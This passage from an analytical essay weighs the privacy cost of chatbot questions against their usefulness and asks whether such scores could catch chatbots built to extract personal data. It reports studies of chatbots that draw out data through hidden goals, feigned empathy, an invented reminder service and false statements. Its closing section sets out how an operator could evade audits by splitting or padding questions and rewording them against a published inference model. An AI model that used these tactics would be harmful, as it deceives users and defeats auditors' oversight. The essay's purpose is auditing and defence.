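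Huang and colleagues say the assistant could have asked for a refrigerator without giving the reason. That resolves the insulin case but leaves open who should decide when no such compromise is available. They recommend that an assistant explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending anything revealing.

Users are the best judges of what they would rather keep private, but they may not know what is relevant. A runner who has fainted during exercise might see no reason for a chatbot to ask about it. A doctor would see the reason, but can't say whether this runner would accept a less suitable plan to avoid discussing it. Models can label thousands of questions cheaply, but their poor predictions in the removal tests suggest that their labels need checking against actual responses.

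For deployed systems, Zhang, Han and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for the work set the scope with a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field, and that people review ambiguous items. They exclude the agent itself from the decision. For a public chatbot, the person responsible for the work usually works for the company that receives the data, so an outside evaluator would do better to choose independent experts.

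Before they see any transcripts, the experts can decide what a good response must achieve. Removal tests can then estimate how much each of the user's answers improves the response, and users can say whether they would give that answer for that much improvement. If the experts still disagree about a question, such as whether a beginner's running plan needs the user's age, the evaluator can calculate the results both ways and report whether the ranking of the chatbots changes.

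## Weighing the gain against the need

Suppose an evaluator has estimated the task gain and the expected information gain (EIG) of five questions that a chatbot might ask before writing the running plan. Task gain now runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the difference between a useless plan and an ideal one. The EIG covers every attribute the evaluator wants to protect. The values are invented.

| Question | Task gain | EIG (bits) | EIG ÷ task gain | Task gain minus 0.1 per bit | Task gain minus 1 per bit |
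|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How old are you? | 0.05 | 1.57 | 31 | −0.11 | −1.52 |
| How many minutes can you run without stopping? | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Do you have a condition that limits exercise? | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.21 | −0.15 |
| Which city do you live in? | 0.02 | 6.0 | 300 | −0.58 | −5.98 |
| What is your favourite colour? | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | −0.001 | −0.02 |

It is easy to accept the running-time question and reject the city question. The health question is harder to judge because it is both useful and fairly revealing.

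### Bits per unit of help

The simplest rule divides the EIG by the task gain. An auditor who sorted the questions by this score would look at the city question first, which is sensible. But the favourite colour question scores 20 and the health question 1.6, so the colour question looks about twelve times as bad, even though it reveals only a twentieth as much. It scores high because the answer barely helps with the task, so the EIG is divided by a very small number.

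Using the ratio assumes that only the proportion between the two quantities matters. That suits someone who can reveal a fixed number of bits and wants as much help as possible in return, but an auditor looking for harm also needs to know the amounts.

The ratio is also unstable when the task gain is tiny. No judge could reliably tell a gain of 0.001 from one of 0.0001, but the smaller figure would raise the colour question's score from 20 to 200, close to the city question's score. The ratio is undefined when the task gain is zero.

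### A price per bit

A second rule subtracts a charge for each bit:

net value = task gain − price × EIG

With a penalty of 0.1, the health question is well worth asking, and the colour question looks pointless but harmless because its net value is almost zero. With a penalty of 1, the chatbot shouldn't ask the health question. Only the running-time question has a positive net value with both penalties.

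This rule and the ratio agree more than the table suggests. A question has a positive net value exactly when its task gain divided by its EIG, which is the inverse of the ratio, is greater than the weight the rule puts on EIG. This *break-even weight* is 3 for the running time, 0.63 for the health question, 0.05 for the colour, 0.03 for age and 0.003 for the city. The two rules rank questions differently because net value also depends on how large the gain and the EIG are, not only on their ratio.

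The rule requires the evaluator to measure help and privacy on the same scale. It assumes that every bit of information revealed is equally harmful, regardless of which attribute it concerns or how much the user has already revealed. Because both figures are averages across users, a better plan for one user can offset another user's loss of privacy.

### Dominance

A third rule doesn't require the evaluator to decide how much help justifies each bit revealed. One question *dominates* another if it reveals no more, helps at least as much, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. The running-time question dominates both the age question and the city question, since both reveal more and help less. The evaluator doesn't need exact figures, because the result would be the same whether the city question revealed four bits or eight.

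However, the running-time question also dominates the health question, which reveals more (0.40 bits against 0.10) and has a smaller task gain (0.25 against 0.30). No question dominates the colour question, because all the others reveal more. Applying the rule literally would mean discarding the health question and keeping the colour one.

The chatbot can ask about both running time and health, so it is a mistake to compare the questions by dominance, which applies only when the chatbot must choose between them. Knowing how long someone can run doesn't reveal whether they have a heart condition.

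The evaluator can compare sets of questions instead. If the gains add up, asking about running time and health gives a task gain of 0.55 for 0.50 bits, and no other set dominates that one. Of the 32 possible sets, ten are undominated. Every undominated set that includes age also includes running time and health, and every one that includes the city also includes running time, health and age. So whatever weight the evaluator gives to each bit revealed, the chatbot should ask about running time and health before age, and about the city only after age. The evaluator still has to choose a weight to decide where the chatbot should stop. The order could also change if the gains don't add up, as when two facts are useful only together.

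### Less revealing substitutes

Dominance works best for comparing questions that are alternatives to each other, such as two ways of finding out the same thing. The *substitute test* compares a question with the least revealing one that serves the task equally well, and any difference in expected information gain (EIG) between the two is avoidable.

Suppose users are equally likely to be any age from 18 to 81, and the plan depends only on whether they are 50 or over. A date of birth reveals about 14.5 bits, a choice of four 16-year bands reveals two, and "Are you 50 or over?" reveals one. A chatbot that asks for the date of birth therefore collects about 13.5 bits that don't affect the plan. If the city matters only because of the heat, asking "Are your summers hot?" would reveal at most one bit instead of six.

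Zhou and colleagues search for something close to this: the most private version of a prompt that still passes a quality check. An evaluator can't list every possible question, so the best substitute the evaluator finds shows only the minimum amount of disclosure that the user could have avoided.

Bands can be wide without much loss of accuracy. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) coarsened a dataset used to predict whether people have a job. The method reduced 196 possible values across 16 attributes to 34 groups, with everyone aged 20 to 63 in a single group. The classifier's error rose by only 0.01. Ten of the attributes, including race and ancestry, could be dropped.

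The chatbot can also offer the bands itself. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes forms on which users choose a range instead of giving an exact value. The forms can adjust later ranges based on earlier choices, so users can be vaguer about whatever they consider most sensitive.

A substitute can also be a different source of the same information. In an example from *PrivacySkills* (2026), an agent booking a ride from an airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page or open the user's travel account. All three give the same answer, but opening the account may also expose passport and payment details, so asking the user can be less intrusive.

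Vaguer wording doesn't always protect people, though. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to draft a reply that achieves the user's goal while revealing as little private information as possible, which they call *information sufficiency*. Seven language models wrote replies for users in 792 scenarios, either leaving private details out, making them vaguer, replacing them with invented ones, or doing nothing to protect them. A simulated recipient followed up twice, and another model then tried to guess the details. An exact guess scored 1, and a guess in the right category scored 0.5.

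| Strategy | Average leakage | Usefulness (0 to 1) | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.294 | 0.952 | 6.2 |
| Detail left out | 0.165 | 0.824 | 8.3 |
| Detail made vaguer | 0.237 | 0.806 | 11.8 |
| Detail invented | 0.216 | 0.938 | 3.9 |

On these averages, leaving a detail out and inventing one both dominate making it vaguer. Xiao and colleagues also describe vagueness as dominated by no protection, but vagueness leaked less than no protection with all seven models. It ranks below no protection only on their combined score, which multiplies privacy by usefulness.

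Their explanation is that vague replies sound evasive and so invite more questions. That problem should be smaller when the chatbot itself asks for an age band, because it isn't pressing for the exact age. But if it then asks "Early fifties or late fifties?", most of the benefit disappears. The evaluator should therefore score a substitute question together with the questions that follow it.

Invented details did best overall, but they are a poor basis for a running plan, which has to suit the user's real body. Xiao and colleagues exclude medical settings where accurate information affects treatment. Liu and colleagues found that when users wanted a task done, replacing health details with invented ones scored about 14 points lower than removing them. In personal conversation, where the details mostly set the tone, invented ones did slightly better than removal.

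### Stopping when the result is settled

A chatbot may not need to ask every user the same questions. *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) presents a method for classifiers that requests one fact at a time and stops once the remaining facts are unlikely to change the result.

Their example is a lender that knows each applicant's job but not their location or income. Each fact is a number between −1 and 1, and the lender approves the loan if

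job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0

If an applicant's job score is 1, the total can't fall below zero, so the lender can approve the loan without asking anything else. If the job score is −0.9, the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. If this applicant then reveals a location score of 1, the highest possible total falls to −0.9, so the lender can refuse the loan without learning the income.

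Tran and Fioretto call a set of revealed facts a *core feature set* if it determines the result with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the missing facts would have changed it. To choose the next fact, the method estimates how uncertain the result would remain, on average, after learning each missing fact. It therefore measures expected information gain (EIG) about the decision rather than the person.

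In tests with neural networks and δ set to zero, users could withhold more than half of their sensitive facts, and up to 90% on some datasets, with little loss of accuracy. With linear classifiers like the lender's, accuracy did not fall at all. A running-plan chatbot could use the same idea. If every beginner who can run for only two minutes gets the same walking plan, the chatbot doesn't need to ask those users their age.

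The method is meant to reveal as few facts as possible, and it counts them all equally. If a date of birth and a favourite colour would each settle the result, it does not favour asking for the colour. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which models conversations with a language model, has a similar limitation here. It measures the burden on the user by how many questions they answer, not by what the answers reveal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, points to another problem. Methods that select or omit whole attributes may reveal more detail than necessary about the ones they select. Combining early stopping with the substitute test would address both problems, since the chatbot would ask fewer questions and make each one less revealing.

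### Setting the price from a survey

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, used the priced difference to decide which facts about a user a search engine should use:

net value = utility − λ × privacy cost

The utility is the number of bits by which the facts narrow down which page the searcher wants. The privacy loss is the average chance that an adversary's best guess at the searcher's identity is right, plus a fixed penalty for each fact based on its sensitivity. The weight λ sets how much this loss counts against the utility. Krause and Horvitz reject entropy as a measure of identifiability because a one-bit gain counts the same however few other people fit what is known about the searcher.

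They score facts together as a set. They expected each additional fact to help less and reduce privacy more than the one before, since a searcher who already matches few people is easier to single out. Logs of 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers matched both expectations.

The researchers surveyed 1,451 people to find how much better search had to be to justify a loss of privacy. Respondents rated how sensitive it would be to reveal their location at levels from a world region down to an address, and said how much the search engine would have to improve before they would share information of a given sensitivity. The researchers counted a doubling of performance as one bit. Matching these answers to the identifiability of locations in the logs gave a λ of about 5.12, which means search had to improve by about half a bit to justify a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of identification.

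At that setting, the method chose seven facts, including the user's age group and whether they had made the same search before. Together they gave about 1.4 bits of utility, compared with a maximum of about 1.9 when the researchers ignored privacy. The method picked occupation first but later dropped it because it was sensitive and added little to the other facts.

The amount that respondents wanted in return for their information shouldn't be applied to chatbots. They came from a survey distributed within Microsoft, and the researchers told them that the search engine would use the information for one search and then discard it. People would probably want more from a chatbot that keeps their answers. The procedure is easier to reuse. An evaluator could ask runners how much better a plan would have to be before they would reveal their age or a health condition.

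### Weights for sensitivity

If every bit has the same penalty, a bit about a diagnosis counts as much as a bit about a home town. The evaluator can multiply the bits for each attribute by a *sensitivity weight*, which amounts to setting a separate penalty per bit for each attribute. With a base penalty of 0.1 per bit, a health weight above 6.25 makes the net value of the health question negative. A weight meant to protect people with a heart condition could therefore lead to a plan that is dangerous for them.

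Rare conditions are also a problem, because their EIG is so low that even a large weight may have little effect. The fixed penalty that Krause and Horvitz use avoids this, since it doesn't shrink as the condition gets rarer.

Weights also make the order of counting matter when attributes overlap. For the users of the walking app, "Are you 60 or over?" reveals one bit in total about age group and retirement. Suppose retirement has a weight of 3 and age a weight of 1. If the evaluator counts age first, the answer adds nothing further about retirement, and the weighted score is 1. If the evaluator counts retirement first, it accounts for 0.61 bits and age for the other 0.39, so the score is 2.22. Without weights, the score would be 1 in either order. Counting the attribute with the higher weight first is more cautious, because the information the two attributes share then gets that weight.

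People disagree about what the weights should be. Zhou and colleagues asked at least five raters which of two versions of a message was more private, and the raters' agreement was below 80% in more than half of the cases. The researchers also allow for circular preferences, which no set of weights can reproduce. For example, someone might find A more private than B, B more private than C, and C more private than A.

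How sensitive people consider a fact also depends on the setting. In Krause and Horvitz's survey, respondents rated whether they were at work while searching as the most sensitive fact. This makes sense for employees surveyed at their company, but it would be an odd basis for choosing a running app's weights. Weights should come from people like the chatbot's users, and the evaluator should check whether other plausible weights change the results.

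### The value judgement in a price

One objection to the priced difference is that it hides a value judgement. A net value of 0.21 depends on somebody's decision that one bit of privacy is worth a tenth of the difference in quality between a useless plan and an ideal one, even though the number looks like a measurement. Users never agreed to that exchange rate, and some would refuse to give up health information however much it improved the plan.

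The objection is right that setting a value on a bit requires a judgement, but so does setting a fixed threshold. Suppose a policy forbids any question that reveals more than 0.3 bits. It rules out the health question, which is reasonable only if a bit is worth more than 0.63, and allows the colour question, which is worth asking only if a bit is worth less than 0.05. Although the policy sets no explicit value on a bit, it implies a much higher one for the health question than for the colour question.

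A limit on the whole conversation is more consistent. If the answers can reveal at most 0.5 bits in total, the most helpful choice is to ask about running time and health, and any weight on privacy between 0.05 and 0.63 leads to the same choice. Krause and Horvitz describe this connection in general terms, explaining that one can look for the best result under a privacy limit by trying different weights. Even a complete ban on health questions is a judgement that no improvement in the plan, including avoiding an injury, could justify asking.

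The weighting can also change which method looks best. Xiao and colleagues rescored the same replies using several other ways of combining privacy and usefulness. Inventing details came first in all but one. When privacy made up 70% of the score, leaving details out came first by 0.002.

Liu and colleagues let users choose whether to put usefulness or privacy first. Their software, which edits prompts before they reach a chatbot, has a mode for each. Their small model kept 63% of sensitive details in the usefulness mode and 18% in the privacy mode. Users can see that they have a choice, though they may not know exactly what each mode removes.

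An evaluator who doesn't want to set the value of a bit for everyone can publish each question's break-even value alongside its task gain and EIG. Someone who values a bit at 0.1 would then accept the health question and someone who values it at 1 would reject it, while both would reject the city question.

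## Whether the scores would single out a chatbot that extracts data

An auditor may want to find chatbots built to collect personal data. Researchers have built such chatbots for experiments, and their results suggest what an auditor could learn about a chatbot from the expected information gain (EIG) of its questions.

### Chatbots built to extract data

In the earliest of these experiments, in 2023, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot had a public role as an engaging conversation partner and a hidden task to find out the user's sex, home location and age. At each turn, it wrote private notes on what it had learned and what to say next. The simulated users were instructed not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time (67.9% for sex, 60.3% for location and 49.6% for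 age). These results cover only the chatbot with the hidden task, so they don't show how much an ordinary chatbot would have learned from the same users.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 502 people each talked to one of twelve chatbots. Each chatbot paired one of three open-weight models with one of four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbots had default instructions. The direct ones asked openly for personal information, and the user-benefit ones were told to help first and then ask. The reciprocal ones did the same but added empathy, stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

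| Chatbot | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Verified cases of fake data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest, usually close to none | Lower | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as many as direct | Higher | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than ordinary | Lower | 4 |

The fake-data counts come from a sample of participants who admitted inventing details and whose claims the researchers could check, mostly against recruitment records. The counts are small, but they differ greatly across four groups of similar size.

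Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective. It collected fewer details than the two blunter strategies, so whether it is the most effective depends on how much an attacker values true answers and unsuspecting users. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones, and none reported discomfort, while participants showed discomfort in a third of the conversations with direct chatbots.

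Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, built a chatbot that estimates how willing each user is to disclose information and how precise their answers are, chooses a conversational strategy to match, and rewrites its messages to seem less intrusive. The 84 participants, mostly students in China, each had nine conversations. In some conversations, the chatbot was set to collect a particular kind of information, such as financial or medical. When it used a strategy, 61.7% of these conversations produced at least one item of the targeted kind, compared with 20.2% for a baseline chatbot.

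The baseline chatbot was also meant to extract data, and it used the same rewriting. The increase therefore measures what the strategies added, not how far the chatbot differed from an ordinary one. The paper also gives a baseline of 32.7% for targeted conversations and doesn't reconcile the two figures. Against this higher baseline, the adaptive strategy's success rate of 73.3% is a 124% increase.

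Users also rated the adaptive chatbot more trustworthy than the baseline, but the difference was significant only in conversations without a target. In the targeted conversations that produced the 205.4% figure, trust was about the same for both.

### Topic and precision

A question score would reflect what an extracting chatbot asks about and how precise an answer it requests. In 85% of conversations with the ordinary chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial, the chatbot rarely asked for personal data. The three extracting types asked much more often. When a direct chatbot follows "Where do you live?" with a request for the specific city, the second question could add ten bits if the first answer named only the country, as in the earlier example with 1,024 towns.

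A question can also score highly when the user refuses to answer it. In one conversation that Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe, the chatbot asked a participant for the login details for a work system. The participant refused, citing company policy, and the chatbot went back to helping with the task. An evaluator who had listed passwords as protected would still give the question a very high score.

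An auditor with many conversations can also check whether a chatbot is targeting a particular kind of information. In *Power of Words*, users disclosed financial information in 60% of conversations when the chatbot targeted it, and in 8% to 15% when it targeted something else. For medical information, the figures were 55% and 8% to 26%. These figures measure disclosures rather than question scores, but they suggest adding up the scores by attribute across different tasks. A chatbot may have a good reason to ask about income while helping with a budget, but if it also asks during requests for recipes and revision timetables, it probably needs a closer look.

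Indirect questions are harder to catch. Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, studied them for benign purposes, such as chatting with older people about things they enjoy while collecting answers for doctors who diagnose dementia. The chatbot has to find the answer to a yes-or-no question while staying on a topic that may be unrelated to it.

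In the paper's example, the topic is fishing and the question is whether the user is particular about audio equipment. The conversation moves from waiting for a bite to listening to music, and the chatbot asks about high-end earphones. The user says they will avoid taking their "pricey stuff".

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had 50 such conversations with people playing assigned characters. The models obtained the answer in 82% to 92% of their conversations, and people in the chatbot's role did so in 88%. But independent raters usually found at least one of the chatbot's messages abrupt. GPT-4o obtained the answer without an abrupt message in only 12% of its conversations, the same share as the human questioners. Claude did so in 2% and Gemini in none. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less abrupt.

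As models improve, auditors may therefore lose abruptness as a clue. A correct score would not depend on it, because the earphones question reveals the same thing however naturally it comes up. But the question would score high only if the evaluator's list of protected attributes included "particular about audio equipment", which is unlikely. If the list contained only age, health, location and identity, the question would score low even if the chatbot got the information it was seeking.

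### Empathy and trust

The reciprocal chatbots asked for personal data about as often as the direct ones, so the scores might not distinguish the two. Their tone affected whether the answers were true.

Suppose a warm chatbot and a blunt one both ask, "How old are you?" If everyone answers truthfully, the question has an EIG of 1.57 bits for both, using the prior from the first-phone example. Now suppose 90% of users tell the warm chatbot the truth and 50% tell the blunt one, while the rest pick an age band at random in proportion to the prior. The EIG falls to 1.16 bits for the warm chatbot and 0.33 bits for the blunt one.

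The setting can also change whether people answer. Zhan and colleagues gave some people a form that offered a more personalised chatbot in return for personal details. On the form, 24% disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that extracts data. A form differs from a conversation in many ways, so this gap can't be attributed to empathy alone. But scoring the form's fields as if everyone would fill them in would greatly overestimate what it collected.

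It seems better to report the score assuming honest answers separately from the measured share of users who answer honestly. The evaluator could combine them by putting the rates at which users refuse to answer or lie to each chatbot into the answer table, but the score would then depend on the test users again, and rating the questions was meant to avoid that.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that checks each chatbot message for five manipulative patterns, including flattery and claims to human-like emotions. None of the five is a request for personal data, so the tool would complement a question score rather than replace it.

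Asking users to report manipulation would probably not work. In an experiment with 150 people, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages they received.

### High scores and intent

A triage nurse asks about chest pain, pregnancy, medication and alcohol. Almost every answer reveals something about the patient's health, so a chatbot doing the same job would get high scores. Its questions would also have a high task gain, since a patient with chest pain needs different help from one with a cold. *PrivacyPeek* judges need by comparing what agents collect with a reviewed minimum. Under that approach, many of the chatbot's questions would count as necessary.

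The scores would make some legitimate chatbots look extractive. In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 human dialogues from oral history, academic interviews, court proceedings and journalism to train agents that elicit information on behalf of an institution. An oral-history interviewer's questions reveal a great deal about the respondent but give the respondent little help, so they would score high on EIG and near zero on task gain. An evaluator could not distinguish these scores from those of extraction without considering the declared purpose and whether the respondent agreed to it.

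Questions that serve no declared purpose are stronger evidence that a chatbot is meant to extract data, but they don't establish it. A model may make small talk because its training data are full of it, and a developer may have copied an intrusive sign-up script without thinking. Leakage can also rise without extra questions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* found this in an ordinary assistant whose memory improved its responses and also led it to presuppose facts about users.

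A chatbot whose operator has told it to extract data can also score low. In Zhan and colleagues' trial, the extracting chatbots based on Mistral-7B, the smaller of the two model families tested, typically asked for personal data in the first two or three rounds and then gradually shifted to just answering questions. An auditor who sampled only the later messages would find little wrong with these chatbots.

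If few chatbots are built to extract data, even an accurate score would flag mostly ordinary ones. Zhan and colleagues put the number of custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store at more than three million. Suppose one in a thousand of three million is built to extract data, and a threshold catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The threshold would flag 2,700 extracting chatbots and about 150,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged chatbots would be built to extract data. These rates are invented, but they show why a high score should lead to an inspection rather than an accusation. The inspector can then look for evidence of intent in the operator's instructions, any hidden notes the chatbot keeps, and where the data go.

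Good service doesn't rule out data extraction either, since the 2013 recommender attack left the recommendations about as good as before. Participants in *Power of Words* often took the chatbot's questions as a sign that it was competent and trying to help.

### A test that would validate the score

No published study appears to have tested whether blind scores for questions can separate chatbots that extract data from ordinary ones, but parts of such a test exist. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) scores models' questions by expected information gain (EIG) about the target of a task rather than about the user. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) provides 1,350 simulated conversations in which an attacker poses as a recruiter, funding agency or journalist to obtain sensitive information.

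The chatbots that extract data and the ordinary ones should carry out the same tasks for similar users. The ordinary group has to include chatbots with good reasons to ask personal questions, such as one that does medical triage. In the 2025 trial, the ordinary chatbots asked so little that counting personal questions would probably have separated them from most of the data-extracting ones. Almost any score would look good in a test that easy.

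The test also needs many independently written chatbots, because a thousand conversations with one extracting chatbot show only how well the score detects that one. The researchers should therefore keep some extraction strategies out of all preparatory work and use them only in the final test.

The scorers see each conversation up to and including the question, but not the reply, the chatbot's instructions or which group it belongs to. Before they start, they fix the list of attributes, the priors and the threshold. Other people judge what the task required using only the user's original request, so that an intrusive question can't influence them.

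The researchers run three simpler methods on the same conversations: a count of personal questions, a filter for personal data, and a language model asked whether the chatbot is collecting more than it needs. The score isn't worth the extra work if it separates the groups no better than the count does.

The choice of filter matters, because beating Microsoft's Presidio alone would prove little. On 60 conversations from the 2025 trial, Presidio's agreement with a human coder was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. A language model trained to extract information reached 0.82.

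A question score can add the most when the clues are indirect. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymiser over Reddit comments to mask places, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing the writer's location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the most obvious clues and by only 8 for the subtlest. The test should include many questions whose answers would contain nothing for a filter to mask.

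The score should also predict which attributes an observer actually infers about the user. A check could follow *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), in which a language model predicted the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 people from their sanitised chat histories. The researchers compared the predictions with the people's own survey answers. They did this at twenty points in each history, from the first 5% of the messages to all of them.

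A validation test could compare an inference model's estimates of users' attributes before and after each reply. Participants would first need to report their true attributes in a separate survey, with the answers hidden from the chatbots. If the score works, questions with higher scores should improve the accuracy of the estimates more on average.

The researchers should report separately how well the score predicts inferences and how well it separates the groups, because it could do one without the other. The triage chatbot and the extracting one might get similar totals even if the score predicts inferences well. If users lied to the bluntest chatbots, the score might separate the groups but predict inferences badly.

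### Splitting questions and inventing tasks

An operator who knows about the score can try to evade it. If the estimates were correct and covered every attribute the operator wanted, the chatbot could lower its total only by learning less about the user. The operator therefore has to exploit errors in the scores or the way the evaluator combines them.

The simplest way to stay under a limit on each question's score is to split the question. Instead of asking the user's age, which scores six bits if 64 ages are equally likely, the chatbot can ask six yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range. Each question scores one bit, which is within a limit of two bits per question, though a running total would show all six bits. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents protect the data they hold, includes yes-or-no narrowing among its attacks.

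*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* divides each question's EIG by the uncertainty left before it is asked, which makes narrowing easier to see. The first of the six questions removes a sixth of the remaining uncertainty, the fifth removes half and the last removes all of it. The fraction can also be large when hardly any uncertainty is left, so an auditor should read it alongside the total.

An operator can also lower the average score by padding the conversation with questions that reveal nothing. If a question about the user's city scores 6 bits, adding 20 such questions brings the average down to 0.29 bits per question. Padding doesn't change the total, but an operator can keep each total low by spreading questions over several conversations or chatbots. The auditor would then need a total for each user across all the operator's services, and couldn't compute it from separate anonymous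 transcripts.

A chatbot can also distort the comparison by inventing a task that makes the information seem necessary. In one *Power of Words* conversation, a student wanted help managing time before exams. The chatbot offered personalised reminders, said it needed a phone number to set them up, and got one, but the reminder service didn't exist. An evaluator who accepted the chatbot's account would conclude that the task needed the number, even though it added nothing to the advice the student had originally requested.

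The case would be harder if the reminders were real, because the student might well want them. The evaluator could then count the reminders' benefit only if the student had agreed to the feature, and could also apply the substitute test. A calendar file on the student's own phone would give the same reminders without revealing the number.

A published scoring tool could help an operator hide data extraction. Sato and colleagues trained GPT-4o to detect abrupt messages, which raised its F1 score from 40% to 88%, and then used it to flag messages for their chatbots to rewrite. An operator could do the same with a published inference model, rewording a question until the model failed to interpret the answers. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some of their inference models private and changing them between audits.

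An operator could also avoid questions altogether. One strategy in *Power of Words* is to state something false about the user, who supplies the truth by correcting it. The evaluator can score such a statement like any other assumption about the user.
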